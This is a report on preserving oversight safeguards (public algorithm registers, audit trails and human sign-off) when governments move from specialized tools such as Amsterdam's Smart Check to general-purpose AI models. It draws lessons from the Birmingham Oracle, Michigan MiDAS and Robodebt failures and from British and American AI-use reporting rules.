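# Keeping oversight guarantees when institutions replace specialized AI with general-purpose models

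## Specialized tools, general-purpose models and the three safeguards at stake

Public agencies and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, score risks and draft documents. Until a few years ago, they mostly bought or built a separate tool for each job and could fit safeguards to that job: an entry in a public list of algorithms, a log of decisions, and a rule that an official must approve the result. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, agencies and individual employees began giving the same kinds of work to general-purpose models, which will attempt nearly any task described in ordinary language. Researchers have published few before-and-after studies of offices that made this change, so there is little direct evidence on whether the old safeguards still work, and most arguments about it rest on related cases.

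### One office and two kinds of software

A benefits office that receives more applications than its staff can examine closely has to choose which ones deserve a second look. A specialized tool for this job takes in a fixed set of facts about each applicant and returns a score or a label. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) traces the history of one such tool, Smart Check, which the city built. Smart Check weighed 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file, to produce a risk score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using an algorithm that searched for facts in the applications that tended to go with a later finding of error. Smart Check could not do any other task, such as translating a letter.

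A developer trains a general-purpose model on a very large body of text, without a particular office in mind, and users direct it with written instructions called prompts. A caseworker could paste in an application and ask whether it looked suspicious, then have the same model summarize the applicant's medical letters and draft the refusal.

A model is different from the product built around it, though people often use one name for both. Under *Recital 97* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a model becomes an AI system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. According to *About GOV.UK Chat*, the British government's assistant for questions about public services runs on the same model as Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, but it draws its answers only from government guidance and links to the pages it used. A wrapper is software of this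 kind, which sits between the user and the model to restrict tasks, add instructions or keep logs.

Sources differ on whether a tight enough wrapper turns a general-purpose model back into a specialized tool. Under *Recital 100*, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, a system built on such a model counts as general-purpose if the model gives it the capability to serve a variety of purposes, which seems to leave room for a locked-down product to fall outside the category. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) takes the opposite view, that the classification follows the model however narrow the packaging, because every product built on the model inherits its learned bias and its ability to produce plausible justifications. Both positions are partly right, since the wrapper determines what staff can ask and what the office records but doesn't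 reveal how the model arrived at a particular answer.

### Five types of system, and what an inspector can do with each

The two-way split between specialized and general-purpose AI hides differences that matter to anyone checking a decision from outside. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into five types, separating them only where a technical difference changes what an official, a citizen or an auditor can do. A gain in accuracy alone does not move a system into another type.

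| Type | Where its behaviour comes from | What an outside inspector can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the rules | Read the rules and trace a case through them | Florida's ACCESS platform for benefits eligibility |
| Glass-box | An algorithm learns rules from data, in a form experts can read | Read which factors raise or lower a score | Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores child-welfare risk from 1 to 20 |
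| Black-box | An algorithm learns rules for one task, in a form even experts cannot usefully read | Feed in test cases and compare the results; explanations are approximations | Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants |
| General-purpose | A provider trains a model for broad ability; users adapt it to a task | Test behaviour on the local task, but depend on the provider for facts about training | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners |
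| Agentic | A model pursues a goal through a series of actions | Monitor it while it runs and intervene | Estonia's Bürokratt, still under development |

Smart Check belongs in the glass-box row because the city chose a method that lets people see how each factor affected the score. Being readable did not make it fair, nor does it make hand-coded rules fair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months. Anybody can read that rule, but it may still exclude women on maternity leave. Systems can also accumulate thousands of rules, until no reader can follow how they interact.

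Agentic systems are a special case of general-purpose ones, which are a special case of black boxes. An office that replaces a glass-box sorting tool with a general-purpose model therefore loses the readable logic. It also loses control of the training, which an agency with its own black box would typically have kept. Rystrøm and colleagues see responsibility as the safeguard most under threat, because the model's developer, the platform provider and the agency each control only part of the outcome. They also warn that an agency may rely on the provider's general benchmarks instead of testing the model on its own task. Their example is MyCity, which New York launched without enough testing on local law and which wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

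The agentic row raises a problem with the timing of oversight. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials from six agencies. It found that compliance staff get involved when there is a new project, a new kind of data or a new stage of deployment, and that oversight mostly stops after approval. Six interviews in one country cannot establish how governments behave in general, but an office organized this way would have nobody watching while an agent worked through its cases.

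### The safeguards

An oversight guarantee is an assurance that someone accountable can see, reconstruct or stop a decision. Three safeguards provide most of this assurance, and Smart Check illustrates them.

Transparency means that outsiders can find out that a tool exists, what it is for and what information it uses. Governments often provide it through a register, a published list of their algorithmic tools. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch national Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists the tool's purpose, the databases it drew on and its current status, "out of use".

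An audit trail is a stored record that lets an outsider reconstruct how an individual decision was made. The benefits office's audit trail would include the facts the applicant submitted, the version of the tool that processed them, the score, and what each official did next. With a fixed scoring tool, an auditor can also attempt a replay by running the stored facts through the stored tool to see whether it produces the same score.

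Human sign-off is approval by a named official before an output takes effect. Amsterdam had several layers of it. According to the Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, another investigated it, and a third, from the income department, made the final decision.

Each of these safeguards can be built in or procedural. A safeguard is built in if the case-management software keeps a file open until an official has entered an approval. It is procedural if a manual requires officials to review every flagged file but the software would let them skip the review. Amsterdam's defences against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) were procedural, consisting of work instructions and training.

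The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 14* covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses with serious consequences. It separates measures that the provider builds into the system from measures that the provider identifies and leaves to the organization using it. *Article 12* requires logging capability to be built in, so high-risk systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events. Auditors will recognize the distinction too, since the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* treats the design of automated and manual controls together.

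When an institution replaces its software, it loses any safeguard built into the old program unless someone specifies it again for the new one. Procedural safeguards stay in the manual, where they can look intact long after they have stopped fitting the work.

### Three routes to a switch

A task can move from a specialized tool to a general-purpose model (a "switch") through formal replacement. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot, and the government is rebuilding it around a large language model that will query public databases on a citizen's behalf. A project like this has plans, contracts and a launch date, so people have occasions when they can ask what happened to the log.

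Staff can also drift into using general-purpose models. In December 2023 a government department in the Australian state of Victoria reported that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT in drafting a report for the Children's Court. The report played down the risks to the child, but it did not change the outcome of the case, according to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's information commissioner, OVIC, found that the department had not taken reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate or to prevent its unauthorized disclosure. The commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools.

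The Victorian worker was not replacing a specialized tool, so the case is only an analogy for the benefits office, though an uncomfortable one. A caseworker there could start pasting applications into a chatbot while the official sorting tool kept running. The tool's register entry and log would still be in order, but the caseworker would be forming the judgement that mattered outside it.

Replacement is least visible when the interface stays the same. In a written answer about GOV.UK Chat in October 2025, a British minister confirmed that earlier versions had tested OpenAI's models and that the current phase was evaluating Anthropic's (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). The service kept its name and its function. The stakes were modest, because one general-purpose model replaced another during development and the tool gives guidance without making decisions (DSIT, *GOV.UK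 Chat*). But a general-purpose model can replace a specialized tool in the same way. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the word "chatbot" has covered hand-coded conversation trees and, more recently, agents built on general-purpose models, while the window in which people type has barely changed.

### When checking becomes optional

Relins and Birks, who work at the University of Leeds and write mainly about policing, argue that any of these routes can weaken oversight, even if an office can test a general-purpose model as carefully as it tested the old tool. They say the old testing was part of building the tool, so it didn't depend on a separate decision to be careful.

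The benefits office illustrates their reasoning. To train a sorting tool, the office must first define a correct result, because training needs a target. It must also gather past cases with known outcomes, which people can then inspect. Training reduces a measure of the gap between the tool's predictions and those outcomes, so the office has an error rate before the tool is used on live cases. It can also break the errors down by sex or nationality. Since the tool returns only a score, everyone can see where its contribution ends and the official's responsibility begins. Because all this is slow and expensive, few tools get built, and auditors have some hope of keeping up.

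A general-purpose model removes the need for the construction work, because the office can put a new use into operation just by writing a prompt. The office may still define the task, look for bias and count mistakes, but Relins and Birks describe those steps as "layered on top of a deployment that is already complete". They doubt that human review can compensate for this, and they recommend pausing operational use in policing.

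Amsterdam's experience shows what testing a specialized tool can reveal. In May 2022, the city's analysts found that their first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality. They reweighted the training data until the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed. In a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, however, bias reappeared in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. The tool was also no better than caseworkers at spotting applications that needed attention, and the city stopped the pilot in November 2023. All these findings depended on outputs that someone could count. If a chatbot had instead written a paragraph of impressions about each applicant, the city would first have had to define what counted as an error.

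Relins and Birks make a conceptual argument, without before-and-after data from a real office, and they overstate it in places. They hold that accuracy cannot be quantified over unbounded outputs, but the GOV.UK Chat team measured it and raised the score from 76% to 90%, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). The developers also scored answers for completeness and for how strictly they followed official guidance, as *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains. Outsiders can run similar tests. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, put more than 22,000 synthetic questions about public services to models from several companies and compared the replies with government sources.

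In both exercises, the testers had an official answer to mark against, which an office judging whether an applicant's story is coherent does not have. Only the part of the argument about choice still holds, but it is strong, because GOV.UK Chat's error rate is known only because a team decided to measure it.

The claim about bias is also too strong. Training a specialized tool produces an overall error rate, but it doesn't require anyone to break that rate down by nationality. Amsterdam did so because it had learned from earlier scandals. And if past investigators made more mistakes about one ethnic group, a tool that uses their findings as training labels may learn those mistakes and score well for repeating them.

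Those scandals are the main reason not to idealize the starting point. The Dutch national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles in its childcare benefits system. Over six years, it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Rotterdam's tool for detecting welfare fraud was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center account, agencies sometimes put such systems to work without testing them for bias or effectiveness. Lighthouse Reports, the journalists' group behind several of these investigations, recalls in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that agencies usually stonewalled for months or years before it could get code and documents.

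Relins and Birks concede that narrow tools were never safe by default. Their point is stronger as a claim about what outsiders could examine. A specialized tool had a defined output, a training set and a way of counting errors, and a determined outsider could eventually demand them. Lighthouse Reports audited Amsterdam's Smart Check by sending tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. When a general-purpose model replaces such a tool, there may be no equivalent materials to demand. The old documentation shouldn't be trusted automatically, though. Amsterdam's register entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes Smart Check as fairer than existing practice and better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate, almost two years after the city stopped a pilot that had found otherwise.

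## How controls were lost in earlier government system replacements

Inquiries into the worst failures in government system replacements record which controls disappeared and when. Three well-documented cases are a council finance system in England, a fraud-detection system in Michigan and a debt-recovery scheme in Australia. None involved a general-purpose model, so they support conclusions about switching to one only by analogy. But they show in detail how an organization can lose a check it relied on, and how long it can take to fix the resulting problems.

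### Birmingham's finance system

Birmingham City Council, the largest local authority in Europe, had run its finances on SAP software since the late 1990s. It had customized this software heavily, according to Computer Weekly's *Birmingham City Council's Oracle implementation explained* (2024). In 2019 the council chose to replace it with a single Oracle cloud platform for accounts, payroll, purchasing and personnel.

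An accounting system normally contains several controls. It lets an auditor trace an entry in the ledger back to money in the bank. It can enforce segregation of duties, the rule that no employee may both enter and approve the same payment. It also produces the reports managers use to check whether they are overspending.

The council switched from SAP to Oracle on 11 April 2022 without a dummy run or any parallel testing. In *Value for money and accountability*, Brackley and Leaver (2024) found that the new system at first lacked audit-trail functions and segregation of duties, which exposed the council to fraud. Staff could not trace tens of thousands of cash transactions to the accounts. The system produced more than 70,000 transaction errors, and the council hired many temporary workers to investigate and correct them by hand. By the end of January 2024, departments had gone nearly two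 financial years without a budget monitoring report. Brackley and Leaver, accounting academics commissioned by three trade unions, found no sign of comparable trouble in the accounts prepared under SAP.

Council officers knew about the problems long before councillors did. The council's external auditors, Grant Thornton, concluded that officers knew about them throughout 2022 and up to March 2023, but could find no report from that time that set them out clearly for councillors. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*, the auditors described a culture in which senior people did not want to hear about problems or staff were uneasy about raising them. In June 2023, 14 months after the launch, the cabinet received a report admitting that critical parts of the system were not working properly. The auditors made formal recommendations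 that September and published a full investigation in February 2025.

Grant Thornton has a stake in the matter because Brackley and Leaver questioned its conduct as auditor. Grant Thornton (2024) replied that their report gave "significantly inaccurate and misleading information" about its role. But both sides describe the council losing control of its finances after the launch.

The cost is harder to establish because the published totals cover different things. Brackley and Leaver took most of the figures up to 2024 from council papers. *Birmingham City Council's IT chaos as costs soar to £109m* gives the auditors' total from 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project* gives the latest forecast.

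| Date of figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | £19m | Original budget |
| March 2021 | £39m | Budget at final cabinet approval |
| January 2024 | £100m | Estimated direct cost of implementation |
| February 2024 | £131m | £86m already spent, plus £45m budgeted to April 2026 |
| February 2024 | £216.5m | The £131m, plus £85.5m in abandoned savings and shortfalls in local taxes |
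| February 2025 | About £109m | Grant Thornton's total for fixing the system |
| January 2026 | £144m | Forecast for the programme up to 2027/28 |

The council issued a notice of effective bankruptcy in September 2023. Computer Weekly's *Auditor* reports that the auditors called the software a contributory factor, not a fundamental one. But Brackley and Leaver consider the software a likelier explanation than the unaudited £760 million estimate for equal-pay claims, which the council blamed at the time.

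### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The new system determined whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Until August 2015, it could issue a fraud finding without any employee reviewing the case or signing off on it.

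Journalists and the people the agency had accused drew attention to the errors. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) recounts a year of local reports about innocent people the agency had fined tens of thousands of dollars. In autumn 2015, the agency said that employees would begin double-checking the system's findings. The following April, the state's auditor general found that the agency also needed to explain its accusations better to the people it accused.

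An error rate became public only in December 2016, more than three years after the launch. It was 93%, and it covered only the cases in which the computer system had made the determination, not all of the agency's fraud findings (Associated Press, 2017). The agency reviewed more than 20,000 of these computer-decided cases in 2016, which implies over 18,000 wrong findings. People often quote the rate without saying which cases it covers. For example, a letter by the agency's director, Dale (2023), refers only to "a 93% error rate in making false fraud findings".

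The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but in which employees had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the first 14,454. Reviewers upheld 7,582 findings and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, so having an employee somewhere in the process did not prevent frequent errors. The gap between 93% and 47.5% does not measure the benefit of human review, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

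The information those employees had may be part of the explanation. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's quarterly wages. An employee who saw only the averaged figure would have had little reason to doubt it.

Since August 2015, the agency has allowed only trained staff to make fraud determinations, which restored the control years before it had new software. In 2022 it began working with Deloitte on a $78 million replacement for MiDAS. Dale promised that the new system would give the agency easier access to its own data.

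### Australia's Robodebt

Averaging caused harm on a larger scale in Australia. In a scheme popularly called Robodebt, the Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to Services Australia, which now administers those payments, the scheme ran in various forms from early 2015 to late 2019.

Before Robodebt, the department already compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch could lead to a manual review. The department selected the files with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment, about 20,000 a year according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), and a compliance officer checked each one for relevant information. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt based solely on averaged income.

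Averaging spreads a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they appear to have hidden earnings while claiming. A compliance officer with the payslips could have seen the mistake at once. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that averaging as the scheme used it did not produce accurate results.

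The government was slow to respond to early public criticism of the scheme. The department introduced the online platform in September 2016, and *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes heavy public criticism by the end of that year. The government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. By then, The New Daily (2023) reported, it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. It agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

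Robodebt is an imperfect example of a control being lost without anyone deciding to remove it. The government introduced the scheme as a budget measure, and having an officer examine every file would have reduced the savings. The department may have cut the manual check to save money, without thinking enough about the errors it had been catching.

### Ways a migration loses controls

Birmingham council's trouble with bank reconciliation, the matching of money that arrives in the bank to the accounts it belongs to, shows how a control can depend on customization. Computer Weekly's *How poor IT project management failed Birmingham Oracle implementation* describes a 2019 presentation showing that Oracle's standard product could not handle the council's bank files, which mixed payments from people who owed it money with other receipts. The presentation suggested either a lot of manual work or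 an add-on from Evosys, the firm installing the system. The council's heavily customized SAP system had presumably handled the files, so moving to a standard product meant rebuilding that function. The council still had no working reconciliation when it launched the Oracle system three years later. By April 2024, the manual work was reportedly costing £250,000 a month.

A standard product can also include a control that nobody turns on. Oracle's software had audit-trail functions, but the council launched the system without turning them on. A project team can easily postpone this step because staff can pay suppliers and run the payroll without an audit trail. Turning on the recording later does not recover the missing months, so an auditor may be unable to find out who made an entry during that time.

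Other controls depend on what experienced staff know, such as which totals look wrong and whom to ask about them. Brackley and Leaver write that much of the tacit knowledge behind the council's financial reports stopped working after the change, which left no simple workaround. Turnover among senior and operational staff was high. The council had also ended its contract with Capita, the outsourcing company that ran SAP, in August 2019 and brought more than 300 of Capita's staff in-house. Most were not Oracle specialists, so the council could lose the benefit of their experience even if they stayed. The evidence for this mechanism is less direct than for the others because it links staffing to the failure of the whole project, not to a particular missing check.

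Faulty data conversion can make a control ineffective even when it is present and switched on. If staff load an old debt with the wrong balance, the new system will track the wrong amount. The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon* reports that Birmingham City Council has called the poor quality of the data it uploaded a major failing of the first attempt. The repair work includes checking the transferred balances, including those of long-standing debtors. In January 2026, nearly four years after the launch, Grant Thornton's Thomas Foster was still warning councillors that the finance team lacked a well-established process for preparing its data.

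Proper testing might have exposed all of these problems while the old system was still running. Birmingham's auditors found that testing was weak and that the council went live with known risks it had not adequately reduced. Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live* reports that the suppliers also approved the launch. Pressure to keep to the budget, avoid further delay and protect reputations gave senior officers and supplier staff reasons not to object. "There was an optimism bias," the auditor Mark Stocks told councillors, as Computer Weekly reported. Reports to senior managers mentioned risks in the detail but not among the key messages.

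In Michigan and Australia, the control was a person doing part of the work. An employee who has to open a file to finish a case may notice something odd, even if no rule lists this as a safeguard. Once software can finish the case alone, this check is lost unless someone writes it into the new procedure. Relins and Birks describe the same kind of loss when they argue that testing used to be part of building a specialized tool.

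### What might have kept the controls

The usual precaution is parallel running, in which an organization puts the same work through the old and new systems for a time and investigates any differences before turning off the old one. Parallel running would have let staff in Birmingham compare two sets of accounts and find the untraceable transactions while they still had a ledger they could trust.

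Michigan could have done something similar by having employees decide a sample of cases independently. At a 93% error rate, an average of 18 or 19 of every 20 findings would have been wrong, so a few days' work on a small sample would have revealed a problem that took years to become public.

Comparing outputs would not catch everything, though. Two accounting systems can produce identical totals even if only one records who entered each payment. To protect an audit trail or a segregation of duties, somebody has to list the old system's controls and check each one in the new system. Old records need protection as well. Birmingham recognized before its launch that external auditors would still need the SAP data, so it might have to keep the old system running longer.

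Published accounts of replacements that kept their controls are much harder to find, partly because a smooth launch rarely leads to an inquiry. Sandwell, a council bordering Birmingham, offers a partial comparison. Grant Thornton reviewed its Oracle programme in September and October 2023, covering testing, data migration, security and launch plans. This independent review came early enough to change the launch, but it does not show that Sandwell kept its controls.

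Birmingham's second attempt also included precautions that the first had lacked. The council committed itself to Oracle's standard processes, bought separate software for bank reconciliation, and set limits on the defects it would accept. In January 2026, Foster took councillors' questions about the risks. At the time, the council planned to go live in July and allowed for a delay until September. Foster told councillors that lowering governance standards to meet the deadline would be riskier than missing it.

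Without documented successes for comparison, these cases show how replacements lose controls but not how often, and they cannot prove that running the old and new systems in parallel would have prevented any particular loss.

### How far the analogy goes

These systems were technically very different from general-purpose models. Birmingham bought accounting software, and Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic. The lawyer Raymond Sun points out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system".

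However, several of the losses had little to do with the technology. A benefits office that replaces a specialized sorting tool with a general-purpose model can also forget to turn on a log, lose the benefit of its staff's experience, or drop a review because the software no longer requires it. Birmingham is the closest match to such a switch, because it replaced a system built around its own procedures with a product designed for many customers.

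The comparison is weakest for finding and correcting mistakes. Averaging applied the same faulty method each time, so reviewers who understood the fault knew what to look for in the remaining files. A general-purpose model may go wrong in different ways on similar cases, which would make it harder to find everyone affected. Testing such a model before launch is also more complicated than comparing two ledgers.

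All three cases were also official projects, so auditors or investigators could eventually ask the people in charge what had happened. When caseworkers start using a chatbot on their own, as the child protection worker in Victoria did, no manager gets the chance to order a parallel run.

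## Public registers of AI and the uses they leave out

A public register should let outsiders learn about an algorithmic tool without waiting for an inquiry. This works well when each tool has one job, because a list of tools then also shows what officials use them for. With a general-purpose model, a single licence can cover anything from tidying an email to summarizing the file of someone who may lose their benefits. The British and American governments have both written rules that try to address this problem, and their rules and published inventories are direct evidence of what registers leave out. This section has to use a worked example, rather than a documented case, to show how a tool's entry changes when an institution replaces that tool with a general-purpose model.

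### How a register works

British public bodies must register a tool if it influences decisions about people or interacts directly with the public. The American rule is broader, requiring federal agencies to report nearly every use of AI, including uses still in development, and to state how risky each one is.

British departments fill in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) and publish the result on the government's website. Each record describes what data and technology a tool uses and how the department manages the risks, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*. The team that runs the standard revised the template in May 2025 to suit models that somebody else has trained. Departments can now separate the data used to develop a model from the data it handles in use, as the Government Digital Service's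 *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains.

The American form comes from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 possible fields for an ordinary use, including the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its supplier and any demographic variables it takes into account. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. High-impact uses that the agency has fully deployed have nine more fields, which cover matters such as testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals.

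The known readers of these entries are mostly specialists. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, compared two years of American entries and noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had stopped publishing details of how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses. There is less evidence about ordinary readers. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* mentions a March 2026 evaluation of whether British records increase public understanding and trust, but the evaluators analysed the published records, which provide little evidence of whether anyone reads them.

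### Britain's test of influence

The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to central government departments and to public bodies that deal with the public. They must publish a record for any tool in pilot or full use that meets either of two conditions:

- The tool has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect.
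- The tool interacts directly with the general public.

A tool that only scores or sorts cases can have significant influence if it meaningfully assists the process, even if a person makes the final decision. A decision has public effect if, for example, it changes someone's finances, legal position, rights or access to a programme. Processing information that people submitted in an application, complaint or consultation also counts. Models that inform general policy, such as forecasts of demand for a service, usually fall outside the test.

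The same software can therefore need a record in one office and not in another. A department that uses text recognition to digitize old documents for an archive doesn't need one. If it uses the same program on handwritten application forms, it may need one, because the program could misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances.

An annex to the policy applies this reasoning to large language models. It excludes civil servants' ad hoc use of Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarize internal meetings, but includes tools that summarize text from members of the public for officials who will then make decisions. On this reading, a caseworker's use of Copilot to summarize an applicant's medical letters is probably in scope.

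The test applies to uses, but the government expects one record per tool. A department could decide once whether a tool like Amsterdam's Smart Check was in scope, because it did one thing. Whether Copilot is in scope depends on what each employee asks it to do. Departments find their in-scope tools by mapping the tools they have, and a manager could reasonably classify Copilot as office software. A general-purpose assistant can have a record, as the British civil service's Redbox does, but someone must first decide that it needs one.

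The standard is government policy, not law. In *Government Departments* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Ian Murray said that before teams receive money for an in-scope tool, they must commit to publishing a record. The UK Government's official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is less strict. Only teams whose spending requests fall into certain risk categories must explain how they will comply, and answering "no" does not mean automatic rejection. An office that already pays for Copilot may not need to request money before its staff start using it on applications, so this check might never happen.

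Coverage has still improved. The repository grew from 59 records in May 2025 to 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. The Government Digital Service describes this as "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms, but it covers only tools that departments had already recognized as needing a record. In February 2026, Murray told Parliament that no single reporting mechanism counted every AI tool in operation.

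### The American collective category

In its guidance, OMB calls it "impracticable" to report every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI individually. Agencies may instead report 20 common uses collectively, by certifying that they occur. These include writing first drafts, summarizing long reports, sorting incoming emails, generating code and unlocking a phone by facial recognition. Agencies must still report any high-impact use individually, even if it resembles something on the list.

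The United States International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) is an example of what the public gets from collective reporting. It is a table of 11 lines. Nine are for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the other two are for a news-monitoring service and a travel-booking product. Every line gives the same estimate of licences or users, "1-100". The commission found no other AI uses that it had to report.

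Nothing suggests that the commission left anything out. But a reader cannot tell from the description "summarizing the key points of a lengthy report" whether an employee was condensing a travel policy or the evidence in a trade investigation, or whether two people or 90 use AI this way.

### What happens when a classifier retires

Suppose a federal benefits agency uses a specialized classifier to choose which applications to investigate. The agency retires it, and caseworkers start asking a chatbot to summarize each application and point out anything odd. The table compares what the public could learn about the classifier with what it could learn about the chatbot under two ways of reporting its use.

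| Information | Classifier's own entry | Chatbot, reported collectively | Chatbot, reported as high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing applications to investigate | Summarizing long reports | Choosing applications to investigate |
| Output | A risk score | Not stated | A written summary with concerns |
| Training or test data | Past investigations | Not stated | Whatever the agency knows or has tested |
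| Demographic variables | Listed | Not stated | Possibly "none", even if the files mention nationality |
| Testing and appeals | Stated if high-impact | Not stated | Stated |
| Number of users | No field for this | A band such as "1-100" | No field for this |

The old entry would soon disappear too. An agency must mark a use as retired in the next annual inventory but may omit it after that. The agency may not reassign the old identification number, and the form has no field for naming a successor. Someone comparing inventories would see the classifier disappear and an entry about summarizing appear, with nothing to connect them. Britain handles retirement better, because the department changes the published record's status to "Retired".

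Strictly speaking, the agency in this example should not use the collective category, because choosing whom to investigate is not among the 20 common uses and OMB tells agencies to lean towards inclusion when unsure. But summarizing is on the list, so the classification depends on whether the person filling in the form describes what the software does or what the office does with the answer. If an official decides that the use is high-impact, the agency must report most of the missing information and follow minimum risk practices.

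Officials can decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, and agencies reported 110 such uses in the 2025 inventory. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified this by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow". Friedler said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. Friedler is right about the benefits example. A caseworker who reads a chatbot's summary and then decides can honestly say that the summary was not the principal basis, even if it determined what the caseworker noticed. Britain's test, whether a tool meaningfully assists a decision, is closer to Friedler's.

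### What the totals can tell a reader

American agencies reported 3,611 individual AI uses for 2025, up about 69% from 2,133 for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the rise as 105% because it starts from 1,757, apparently an earlier count for 2024.

Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government is using. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI and was now reporting research projects it had previously left out. The totals can also understate growth, because some agencies report their commercial products collectively in a separate list. An agency that replaced a classifier with a chatbot reported this way could end up with fewer individual entries.

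Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses, about 12%, as high-impact. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of them, including a tool that summarizes clinical data. Government Executive also counted 102 individual entries that ran on a version of Copilot. So agencies do sometimes report general-purpose models use by use, and the high-impact rule can make a summarizing tool fully visible. But 102 entries are few compared with the scale of adoption. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

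### The case for grouping common uses

Agencies should not list every use of AI. If 10,000 employees each found five uses for a chatbot, their agency would have 50,000 entries to write and keep up to date. Hardly anyone would read them, and an entry for a model that helped to refuse benefits could go unnoticed among thousands about drafting meeting invitations. This has already happened to a mild degree in the federal inventory, where NASA's research projects have made science the most common category.

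Grouping also makes honest reporting easier, because staff are more likely to admit to using a chatbot if they have to fill in one line instead of a 23-field form. Agencies did not publish separate lists of commercial AI products before 2025, so the public learns something new even from the trade commission's 11 lines.

Australia went further and asked each agency for a single statement about its use of AI, which became mandatory in February 2025. A year later, researchers led by the University of Sydney found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or contained little meaningful information, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). A short disclosure can therefore fail to inform the public even when it is easy for the agency to produce.

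Grouping is sound as long as someone reliably identifies the serious uses. At present that depends on officials noticing when an ordinary product is used in an important decision. An agency could make this easier by listing the kinds of decision it makes and asking every year whether staff use a general-purpose model at any stage of each one. A benefits office, for example, makes only a few kinds of decision about applicants, so its list would stay short however many uses the model had. This approach would still depend on staff answering truthfully, and no government covered here has tested it.

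### Copilot and the closure of Industry Wales

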